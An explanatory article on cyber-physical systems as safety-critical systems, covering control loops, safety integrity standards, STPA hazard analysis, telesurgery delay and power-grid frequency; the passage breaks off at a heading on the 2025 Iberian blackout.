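# Cyber-physical systems as safety-critical systems: surgical robots, driverless cars and power grids

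## What a cyber-physical system is

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process through a feedback loop. Sensors measure the process, a computer calculates a response, and an actuator, such as a motor, brake, valve or circuit breaker, turns the computer's command into physical action. That action changes what the sensors measure next. Surgical robots, driverless cars and power grids are cyber-physical systems, as are chemical plants, aircraft and the heating controls of a large office building. Many such systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment.

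### Origin of the term

Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical systems" around 2006. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, traces "cyber" to the older word "cybernetics". The mathematician Norbert Wiener took that word from the Greek for a helmsman, so it has to do with steering. During the Second World War, Wiener had worked on automatically aiming and firing anti-aircraft guns, using analogue circuits and mechanical parts for the computing. Lee notes that people sometimes confuse "cyber-physical systems" with cybersecurity, which concerns protecting data and need not involve any physical process.

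Feedback control is older still. Cardenas (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, dates the steam governor, which throttled an engine when it ran too fast, to 1788. In recent decades, digital computers replaced relays and analogue circuits, and networks then let engineers put the computer far from the machine.

Lee (2006), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a position paper for an NSF workshop that October, described these systems as integrations of computation with physical processes, usually with feedback loops in which each affects the other. Lee's 2008 paper, *Cyber Physical Systems*, repeated the definition, set out the design challenges and argued that ordinary computing is a poor foundation for such systems because it leaves out time. C, a language that many controllers use, has no way to state a deadline, so a program can run exactly as written and still deliver its answer too late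 for a car that has to brake. Lee drew the strong conclusion that better design processes and more verification would not be enough, and that researchers would have to rebuild the basic abstractions of computing and networking. Engineers have meanwhile gone on building these systems with C, special operating systems and generous safety margins, an approach that requires a lot of testing, as Lee describes at some length.

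NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, the call for proposals that opened the agency's programme, offered about $30 million in the first round and defined the field as the "tight conjoining of and coordination between computational and physical resources". Greer, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things*, counted 35 articles with the term in their titles in 2006 and more than 1,000 in 2017. They also collected 31 definitions and found them largely consistent over the years. The recurring elements were a mixture of physical and computational parts, control of the physical parts by the computational ones, a concern with real time, and a requirement that the system be safe, reliable and secure.

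### Ordinary IT, embedded computers and the Internet of Things

Restarting a payroll server that hangs may delay salaries by an hour, but restarting the computer that controls a turbine at full speed could be dangerous. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws this contrast in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, where "operational technology" means programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Operational technology controls physical things and often cannot tolerate delay or even a brief outage, whereas ordinary IT manages data and can usually tolerate some delay. Human safety comes first in operational technology, while IT puts the confidentiality and integrity of the data first. Operational technology components also stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Because industrial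 plants have adopted the same operating systems and network protocols as offices, hardware no longer reliably distinguishes the two kinds of system, which differ in what the computer is connected to.

An embedded computer does a fixed job inside a product, such as a washing machine. Cyber-physical systems contain many of them. According to Lee's 2008 paper, the change is that these computers are now networked. Most embedded systems had been closed boxes that engineers could test on a bench and trust to behave the same way afterwards. Lee reports that to keep an aircraft's validated flight-control software in production for 50 years, the maker has to buy a 50-year supply of microprocessors at once, all from the same production line, because a newer chip might alter the timing. Engineers can't rely on bench tests in this way for a networked system, because they can't test the software under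 every condition the network might produce.

The Internet of Things is harder to separate from cyber-physical systems. The phrase dates from 1999, when Kevin Ashton used it for radio tags that let computers track goods through a supply chain. His emphasis was on information about objects, while Gill's was on controlling them. *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative*, a set of NSF slides by Branicky, Gill and Midkiff (2008), combined the two in the phrase "Internet of [controlled] things". Later definitions of the Internet of Things also included actuators, which brought the two concepts close enough that Greer and colleagues propose using the labels interchangeably. Lee still prefers "cyber-physical" because it doesn't name a particular technology or industry.

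Greer and colleagues use a smart refrigerator to show that the same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Someone who only browses the web on its door is using ordinary IT. When software reads the refrigerator's thermometer and controls its temperature, the result is a conventional embedded system. If the refrigerator also sends its readings to a remote service that analyses them and dispatches a technician, the whole arrangement counts as both a cyber-physical system and an Internet of Things system.

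A thermostat senses, decides and acts in a loop, which is all that Lee's definition requires, but Greer and colleagues class it as an embedded system rather than a cyber-physical one. For questions of safety, the loop seems a better test than networking. An anti-lock brake can hurt someone whether or not the car has a network connection, while a radio tag that only reports a crate's position doesn't move anything. Networking still matters because it allows more faults and more people to affect the loop.

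### Once round a control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller computes a response and an actuator carries it out. Cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed, is a simple example. Engineers call the target, say 100 km/h, the set point.

The cycle begins when sensors measure how fast the car's wheels are turning. A digital controller cannot do this continuously, so it takes samples at intervals and uses them to compute a state estimate, in this case of the car's speed. The controller can act only on this estimate, which may differ from the actual speed, for instance when a wheel slips on ice. *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap* (Mordecai and Dori, 2017) calls the difference between the real state of the world and the system's representation of it the "cyber-physical gap", and holds that some gap is inevitable in any cyber-physical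 system.

Next comes the decision. The simplest rule makes the correction proportional to the error:

u = K (r − x)

Here r is the set point, x is the estimated speed, K is the gain, a constant that the designer picks, and u is the extra throttle. If the estimate is 96 km/h and K is 2 percentage points of throttle per km/h, u is 8 percentage points. The controller sends that command to the actuator, a small motor that opens the throttle. How quickly the car speeds up depends on its weight, the wind and the slope. Then the sensors measure again. If the speed has reached 98 km/h, the error has halved, so the controller halves the correction.

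This rule corrects for hills even though it contains no information about them. When the road climbs, the car slows, the next measurement shows the lower speed, and the controller opens the throttle further. This is the advantage of feedback over open-loop control, where a fixed setting determines the output whatever happens. On a long climb, however, the car settles somewhat below 100 km/h, because the rule gives extra throttle only while there is a speed error. Practical controllers therefore usually add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts.

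Loops can also be nested. In a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, an outer loop measures the gap and works out a suitable speed, which becomes the set point of the inner loop. According to NIST, loop cycle times in industrial systems range from milliseconds to minutes.

Networks carry measurements and commands between the parts of a cyber-physical system. These messages travel through a few metres of cable in a car, but may cross a whole region in a power grid. Cardenas notes that over the past two decades such traffic has moved from simple serial links to networks compatible with the Internet Protocol.

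People can be involved at almost any point in a cyber-physical system. An operator may only change set points, or may act as the controller, for example by reading an alarm and starting a pump. People can also be part of what the machine acts on. In Greer and colleagues' example of a partly automated car, the passenger is a user, the safety driver is a component of the system, and a pedestrian is part of the environment.

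Learned models are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. They usually produce the state estimate. No programmer can list every way a cyclist may appear in a camera image, but a model trained on a great many images can recognise most cyclists. Some developers also use learned models to make the decision, training a single model to turn camera images into steering commands.

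### A surgical robot, a driverless car and a power grid

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon typically sits at a console a few metres from the patient and moves a pair of hand controllers. This is teleoperation, the control of a machine by a person at a distance over a communication link. Sensors in the controllers measure the position of the surgeon's hands. Software scales the movement down, filters out tremor and calculates how far each joint of the robot's arm must turn for the instrument tip to follow. Motors turn the joints, and sensors measure how far they turned so that the software can correct any remaining error. The surgeon, who decides where to cut, watches the tip through a camera inside the patient and adjusts their hand movements, forming a second, slower feedback loop.

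Surgical robots are now routine hospital equipment. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reports more than 10,000 procedures a day on the systems of one company, Intuitive, which placed another 546 of its da Vinci robots that quarter. Surgery performed from another city is much rarer. Kelly's *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (2026) describes manufacturers as preparing for a day when it could become a viable option for more people.

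A driverless car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Software combines their data to estimate where the car is, what is around it and how each of those things is moving. It then predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. As the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats, many times a second. Most of the difficulty is in the estimation and prediction, so these steps rely heavily on learned models. This control loop runs inside the vehicle, although operating companies keep a radio link to it and have staff who can advise it remotely. In 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a limited number of cities, mainly in the United States and China, and nearly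 every other car on the road has a human driver.

The grid's control loop spans a whole region rather than centring on a single machine. Instruments at substations measure voltage, current and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A control centre polls them at regular intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. Some readings will be missing or wrong, so software there computes the most plausible state of the network from all the available readings. Operators, or programs they supervise, then decide which breakers to switch and how much power each generating station should produce. The station receives that figure as a set point, and its own controllers adjust the turbine.

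Other control loops on the grid act without instructions from the control centre. A protective relay that detects too much current opens the line on its own. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. Cardenas explains that if it falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects some customers in a controlled way, sparing hospitals, so that the generators can stay connected. Electricity networks ordinarily use this kind of computer control in 2026. NIST describes interconnected systems of thousands of utilities and rural cooperatives in the United States that depend on it.

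### One class of machine, or three

*Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wing, 2009), written when Wing was head of NSF's computing directorate, says that autonomous cars, robots and embedded medical devices all have a computational core that interacts with the physical world. NSF had already asked researchers, in a call for proposals, to look for principles that hold in every sector, because solving the problems one application at a time would not work. The call's examples included robotic surgery, collision avoidance and future energy systems. But it was a plan for research, written before anyone had found those principles, and it covered engineering, not law.

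Cardenas, who surveys the whole field, cautions that vehicles, medical devices and industrial systems differ in their standards, requirements, communication technologies and time constraints, so a general statement about cyber-physical systems may fail for any one of them. The three loops partly support this. A surgeon directs every movement of the robot, nobody drives the driverless car, and the grid belongs to many companies and runs continuously. But each step of the cruise-control example has a counterpart in all three machines, so a method that examines a loop step by step ought to work on any of them. It is an open question whether surgical robots, driverless cars and power grids have enough in common for engineers to build them, and governments to regulate them, in the same way.

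## What makes a system safety-critical

A system is safety-critical if its failure could harm people, property or the environment. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, defined the term by those consequences alone, regardless of how likely the failure is. A pacemaker that almost never fails is therefore still safety-critical.

Knight also gave a looser definition, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could have consequences that people judge unacceptable. This makes the boundary partly a matter of opinion, and Knight drew it very broadly. It includes the electricity supply, and also the emergency telephone service, because people would die during a long outage. It even includes software that engineers use only at the design stage. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told reactor operators that users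 had reported 150 errors in two programs for structural analysis. The Commission did not know how the plants had relied on those programs in their safety calculations. Knight also included networks that carry only money or information. This seems too broad to be useful, since almost every large computer system would then qualify. The narrower definition, which concerns people, property and the environment, includes the power grid but not a bank's payment network.

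### Functions rather than devices

Criticality belongs to a function in a particular use, and one device often has several functions. A monitor is safety-critical when a surgeon uses it to watch the tip of an instrument, but not when it is used in the waiting room. Integrity levels, the grades in safety standards that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, also belong to functions. According to Analog Devices' *Safety Matters*, a chipmaker's guide to these standards, a certified component is suitable for functions of a given level but doesn't have a level of its own. Two functions of the same system can have different levels.

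*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It also discusses a simpler product, a lane-keeping assistant in a car whose driver is still paying attention. Two failures involving the same steering system call for different safeguards. If the assistant suddenly wrenched the wheel round, no driver could keep the car in its lane, so the function that limits the steering force needs the strictest automotive safety grade. If the assistant only lets the car drift, the driver will probably correct it, so the maker's ordinary quality control is usually enough.

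### How standards grade criticality

Safety work is expensive, so engineers and regulators use grades to decide how much of it each system needs. Two of the scales below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

| Scale | What receives the grade | Basis of the grade | Grades, lowest first |
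|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems in general | A safety function | How rarely it may fail dangerously | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | A hazard, then the goal of preventing it | Severity, exposure, controllability | QM, then ASIL A to ASIL D |
| IEC 62304, medical software | A software system or part of one | The worst injury it could contribute to | Class A to Class C |
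| FDA device classes | A type of medical device | The regulatory controls it needs | Class I to Class III |
| NERC impact ratings | Computer systems at a grid facility | How much they could disturb the grid | Low, medium, high |

Under IEC 61508, a function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 that is in continuous or frequent use must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours on average. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit for SIL 4 is once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. For functions that rarely have to act, the standard instead limits the probability of failing when needed. Knight mentions that the software for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

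These figures are better suited to hardware that wears out than to software. *Integrity*, a book chapter that quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, reproduces a note that systematic failures, including those due to software, usually can't be quantified. For software, a SIL therefore mostly specifies how developers should work. Analog Devices explains that higher levels call for more measures against errors, which may include extra design reviews and restrictions on risky programming language features. Whether anyone can prove that a finished system meets its failure rate is a separate problem.

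Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard without calculating a rate. They choose a class for severity (S1 to S3, where S3 includes fatal injuries), exposure (E1 to E4, where E4 means the situation is common in ordinary driving) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means fewer than nine drivers in ten could avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the class numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total means "QM", for quality management, which requires no special safety measures. Of the 36 possible combinations, only one is ASIL D and half are QM.

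The hazard's ASIL then applies to the safety goal, the top-level requirement meant to prevent the hazard, and to every requirement that engineers derive from that goal. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) shows how the grade affects the handling of software errors. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the system drops to a reduced service. At ASIL D, engineers also need independent parallel redundancy.

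IEC 62304 classifies medical software only by the severity of the injury it could contribute to. Software that could contribute to a death or serious injury is Class C, software that could contribute to a lesser injury is Class B, and the rest is Class A. Engineers have to assume that the software will fail, so a low failure rate can't lower the class, but a safeguard outside the software can. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the FDA's device classes as low, moderate and high risk, but legally the class determines which controls the agency applies before and after sale. The da Vinci surgical robot is in Class II, the middle class, even though the software that moves its arms could kill a patient and would normally be Class C under IEC 62304.

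NERC rates computer systems whose loss or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. The ratings depend largely on the size and role of the facility, and injury is not a criterion. For example, systems that could disable 1,500 MW of generation at a single power station are rated medium, and those at the most important control centres are rated high.

### Why the grades do not convert

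Engineers sometimes match ASIL and SIL grades. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) has a table that pairs ASIL D with SIL 3, ASIL B and C with SIL 2, and ASIL A with SIL 1, with a warning that the match is approximate. The comparison has some basis because ISO 26262 separately sets a target for random hardware faults. At ASIL D, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The table is a rough guide to strictness, but it can't be used to convert one grade into another because the two standards grade different things.

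An equation from Werling and colleagues makes the difference clear. For a situation that lasts a while, such as following a truck, they calculate the rate of injuries as

injury rate = p_s × λ_b × p_c × p_i

where p_s is the share of driving time spent in the situation, λ_b is how often per hour the system misbehaves in it, p_c is the chance that a collision follows, and p_i is the chance that the collision hurts someone. Suppose that the car spends a tenth of its time behind trucks, the driver prevents nine collisions out of ten, and one collision in ten causes an injury. To keep injuries down to one in 100 million hours of driving, the system may misbehave once in every 100,000 hours behind a truck.

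IEC 61508 grades the last number, λ_b. In ISO 26262, engineers sort the other three into classes of exposure, controllability and severity, and a table gives the ASIL for each combination. As Werling and colleagues point out, a carmaker therefore can't assign an ASIL directly from λ_b and still comply with the standard. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes the same mismatch in different terms, with IEC 61508 separating the amount of risk reduction from the integrity of the function that provides it and ISO 26262 merging the two. Even standards that share the term SIL derive it differently, which was one of the complaints in Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000).

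The medical and grid scales are even harder to compare with the others because neither includes a failure rate to convert. A Class C medical program may run constantly or once in a patient's life, and the grid scale's 1,500 MW is a quantity of power.

### From one car to a fleet

For a single car, one dangerous failure in 100 million hours is close to never. Someone who drives 400 hours a year has a 1 in 250,000 chance of meeting such a failure in any given year. For a manufacturer with a million of these cars on the road, the sum looks different:

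1,000,000 cars × 400 hours × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour = 4 failures a year

The chance of a year without any dangerous failures is about 2%. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, the manufacturer should expect 40 in a year.

Four dangerous failures may cause fewer than four crashes, because some will happen on an empty road. Whether four failures are acceptable depends on the alternative. In an example with illustrative numbers, Werling and colleagues assume that human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, which would be 60 in the 400 million hours that this fleet drives each year. Four failures seem acceptable by comparison, though not to the people in those four cars.

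The 2% figure depends on the cars failing independently, as they do when parts wear out. A software fault is present in every car from the start, and a single event, such as a date the program handles wrongly, could trigger it in thousands of cars within an hour. An average hourly failure rate does not show the risk of so many cars failing at once.

### Three hard cases

If a car's entertainment unit fails, the music stops. But if the unit shares a network with the brakes, a fault that makes it flood the network with messages could delay a braking command. The unit then has a safety requirement that nobody intended, which is that it must not interfere with the brakes. Knight warned in 2002 that when several functions share one platform to save weight and power, engineers lose the physical separation that let them assume one failure couldn't cause another.

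Under ISO 26262, a carmaker has to show that the entertainment unit can't interfere with braking or else develop it to the same grade (ASIL) as the brakes. Carmakers usually put a gateway, a small computer that filters traffic, between the two. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement inherits the highest ASIL of all the goals it serves. The gateway therefore has to meet the brakes' ASIL, because it now serves the goal of keeping them working. According to *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the industry guide SAE J3061 treats every safety-critical system as cybersecurity-critical, but not the reverse. An isolated entertainment unit that stores the driver's contacts may be only cybersecurity-critical, but a path to the brakes makes it safety-critical as well.

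Hospital scheduling software moves nothing, so it isn't a cyber-physical system, but it can still be safety-critical, depending on what it schedules. If outpatient booking goes down for a morning, patients wait and staff use the phone instead, but a delay can kill when the software decides the order of emergency operations. The closest case in Knight is the London ambulance service, which switched from manual to computer dispatch all at once on 26 October 1992. As demand rose during the day, the system more or less stopped working, and many ambulances were badly delayed. Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were harmed as a result. US law nevertheless excludes software that only handles a hospital's administration, including its appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device. Such a program can therefore have no FDA class, but that is little evidence that its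 failure would be harmless.

The last case is a rooftop solar inverter, which converts current from the panels into the alternating current of the grid. When one 5 kW inverter switches off, probably only its owner notices. But many inverters take commands from their manufacturer's server, and one command switching off 600,000 of them at full output would remove 3 GW at once. That is about the output of two very large nuclear reactors, and it is the largest sudden loss that operators of the continental European grid plan for. If the grid lost more than that, the reserves might not hold the frequency, and automatic equipment might start cutting off customers. This is the worst case, on a sunny day. At night, the same command would remove no solar power.

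Each inverter, assessed on its own, correctly receives the lowest grade, but the safety-critical function is the remote command, which runs on a server that may be in another country. Independent faults in a million cars cause four failures scattered over a year, while the remote command to a million inverters causes a single failure of 5 GW.

### Autonomy as a second dimension

In all of these cases the grade depends on what a failure could do, with some allowance for how likely harm is. In August 2026 the FDA put forward a scheme that gives equal prominence to how independently a device acts. The scheme appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or other content in response to open-ended requests. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists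 the four steps on the scheme's first axis: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, repeats some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, although the software only supplies information. Among the fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

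The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The FDA invited comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from the professional society for regulatory specialists. The business lobby's reply, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the two axes to plan testing and risk controls but opposes turning them into a new classification system. It also objects that the paper lacks clear criteria for placing a device on either axis. The criticism is fair because the first axis has no sharp steps. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Covington adds that it isn't clear how the grid maps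 onto Classes I to III, so for now a device's position on the grid can't be converted into a class.

On Knight's definition, autonomy can't be a dimension of criticality. A surgical robot that only follows the surgeon's hands can still kill a patient, while an autonomous vacuum cleaner can do little harm. Lenz offers a better reading, in which the first axis stands in for the probability of harm, because a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less oversight. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, already combines probability with severity in this way, and controllability plays a similar role in ISO 26262. In the truck example, removing the driver who prevented nine out of ten collisions raises p_c from 0.1 to 1. The acceptable rate of misbehavior then falls from once per 100,000 hours behind a truck to once per million, even though the injuries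 are no worse.

The two axes also overlap. The FDA is considering whether functions that patients use directly carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Innolitics reports that this could move a function up the consequence axis. But mistakes are more likely to get through when patients can't spot them, which the first axis was supposed to capture. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise wants the consequence axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output, which would count human review twice.

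Autonomy changes which functions are critical. Drivers do a great deal of safety work that needs no safety rating, such as noticing that the car is drifting out of its lane. Werling and colleagues explain that the existing standards work for assistance systems because a driver can handle most failures that remain after simple safeguards, such as the steering limiter. In a car that drives itself, software has to notice the drift, so a function once rated QM (quality management) may need a high automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

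## How linking software to physical action creates hazards

A program that misreads a camera image does no physical damage on a test computer, but it can kill someone when its output controls a car's brakes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this general point about perception models in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in machines that run on learned models. They add that the machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

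### Fault, failure, hazard and accident

A fault is a defect in part of a system, such as a worn cable or a wrong line of code. A failure happens when a part stops doing what its specification requires. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable, and an accident is the harm itself. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) prefer "loss" to "accident" because "loss" also covers outcomes such as pollution or a ruined space mission.

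They warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. The hazard is that the car is too close to something to stop in time, which can also happen to a car with perfect brakes if its software misjudges the distance. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on things the designers can't control. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the wind may carry it towards a city or out to sea, so engineers concentrate on preventing the release.

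Faults, failures and hazards do not always lead to accidents. A faulty line of code may never run, brakes may fail on a parked car, and a driver may follow a truck too closely for an hour without hitting it. With software, a hazard can also arise when no part has failed.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures. According to Leveson and Thomas, this approach assumes that the parts operate independently, behave in the complete system as they do in isolation, and have no feedback loops between them. A cyber-physical system is built around a feedback loop, so it violates the last assumption.

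Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when the software, operators, procedures and regulators meant to keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, and many result from interactions between parts that each work as specified. One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, it worked only when switches in the landing gear detected weight on the wheels. After an unusually soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, quickly applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

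The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect landing, which gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

Both cases arguably involved a fault in the requirements, but testing each part against its specification would not have revealed it. A second copy of the part would not have helped either, because both copies would have followed the same requirement. Duplication can even introduce new interactions. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the code that managed the duplication.

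Parts still break. The handbook also describes an aircraft battery that its manufacturer had predicted would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. Second, they draw the system, including the people in it, as a set of control loops. Third, they go through each command to find the circumstances in which it would create a hazard. Finally, they work out why a controller might issue such a command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

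The third step relies on a short checklist. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that safety requires | A driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian crossing ahead |
| Giving an unsafe command | A relay on the grid disconnects a power station that is holding down the local voltage |
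| Giving a command too early or too late | A remote surgical instrument cuts after a delay, when the tissue has already moved |
| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | A surgical robot leaves the cutting current on after the surgeon releases the pedal |

Few commands are unsafe in every situation. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, uses the example of a computer that shifts a moving car into park, a command that would be correct at the kerb. The analyst therefore has to write down the circumstances along with the command. According to Thomas's 2013 slides, a controller often gives such a command because its model of the process is wrong, as when the airliner's software treated an aircraft on the runway as if it were still flying.

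Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA identified all the accident scenarios that older methods did, and many more. They developed the method, so their assessment is not independent, but STPA's checklist is still useful because it prompts engineers to ask about timing, which a list of broken parts leaves out.

### What delay does to a control loop

The simplest hazard of delay is that the machine keeps moving while the controller waits for a measurement or the actuator waits for a command. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 9 m in 0.3 seconds. A surgical instrument moving at 50 mm/s covers 10 mm in 0.2 seconds, easily enough to enter a blood vessel.

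Delay can also make a loop unstable. Let x be the distance between an instrument tip and its target, and suppose that the controller moves the tip back at a speed proportional to that distance. If each correction depends on where the tip was τ seconds earlier, then

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

where x′ is the rate at which the error changes and k is the gain, as in the cruise-control rule. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. With delay, the controller continues to push after the tip has reached the target, so the tip overshoots.

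To find the limit, suppose that the tip swings back and forth forever without the swings growing or shrinking, so that x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives

ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match at every moment if ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. The borderline is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57, and the loop is stable only below it. At the borderline, the delay is a quarter of a swing, so the correction is strongest just as the tip passes the target.

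With k = 10 per second, the longest tolerable delay is 0.157 seconds. At 0.1 seconds the tip overshoots, but each full swing is less than a quarter the size of the one before. At 0.2 seconds the swings nearly double every three-quarters of a second, even though the sensor, controller and motor all work perfectly. Halving k makes the loop stable again, but the controller reacts half as strongly to every error.

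### Delay in remote surgery

A surgeon operating over a network faces a similar choice between speed and stability. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review that found that surgeons' movements towards a target start to oscillate as the delay grows. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* notes that surgeons may have to compensate by moving more slowly, particularly near critical structures. Unlike the controller in the equation, surgeons can anticipate and pause, so there is no single delay at which they lose control.

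Their work suffers well before that point. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different levels of experience performed four tasks with a surgical robot at delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They were slower at 70 ms than with no delay. Their speed did not differ significantly between 70 and 100 ms, but beyond that, they slowed further as the delay grew. Experienced robotic surgeons with a delay of up to 100 ms still did at least as well as less experienced people with none.

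Longer delays in telesurgery can injure tissue. In suturing tests described in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators tore the tissue in 2 of 15 stitches with a 600 ms delay and 7 of 15 with a 900 ms delay. With software that predicted the robot's movements, they tore none at 600 ms and three at 900 ms. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, conclude that delays under 200 ms are ideal and 200 to 320 ms may be manageable, but they think that claims about telesurgery go beyond the evidence.

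Delays on modern networks are usually well below these limits. When a surgeon in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001, the round trip took about 155 ms, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. The strongest recent evidence is *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in China that enrolled 72 patients with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour at five hospitals, according to BMJ Group. The trial found that remote surgery was no less reliable than local surgery. Mean round-trip delays were 20.1 to 47.5 ms, according to Medical Dialogues' *Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Surgery Outcomes in Urological Procedures*. At 50 mm/s, an instrument moves about 2.4 mm in 47.5 ms.

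The trial had no major system failures, but it was too small to provide much evidence about rare ones. Even if all 72 operations had been remote, a 1% failure rate would have left about a 50% chance of seeing no failures. Scientists quoted by Medical Brief also cautioned that the risks to patients are not yet fully understood.

Cameras and video processing also add delay to the loop, on top of the network delay. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes a test over 300 km in which commands took 18 ms to arrive but the video took 350 ms. A surgeon moving the instrument at 50 mm/s would have moved it about 18 mm before seeing the result.

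Sometimes the connection fails altogether. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports one liver operation between Wuhan and Guiyang in which a disconnected network cable stopped the surgery for about three minutes. The system in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* had a delay of only about 12 ms, but in the first case a cable came loose and the surgeon at the bedside had to take over.

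### How fast a grid's frequency falls

On the power grid, physics sets the time limit. When a power station suddenly disconnects, customers go on drawing the same power. At first the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the heavy generators still turning, which slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. The initial rate is

rate of fall = f₀ ΔP / (2 H S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the rated power of the system. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored kinetic energy could supply the rated power.

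Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, give the inertia constant H as 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for the Iberian grid at the time of the 2025 blackout. Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout* puts Spain's generation shortly beforehand at 32.4 GW, which can stand in for S, the system's rated capacity. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* gives the initial loss as 2.2 GW. If Spain's grid had been isolated and had lost all of that at once, its frequency would have fallen by 0.6 to 0.8 Hz per second, dropping from 50 to 49 Hz in about a second and a half, too quickly for any operator to respond.

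In reality, the trouble began with the voltage. The power stations disconnected over about 20 seconds, while Spain was still connected to the rest of Europe, whose generators shared the load. The frequency collapsed only after that connection failed.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

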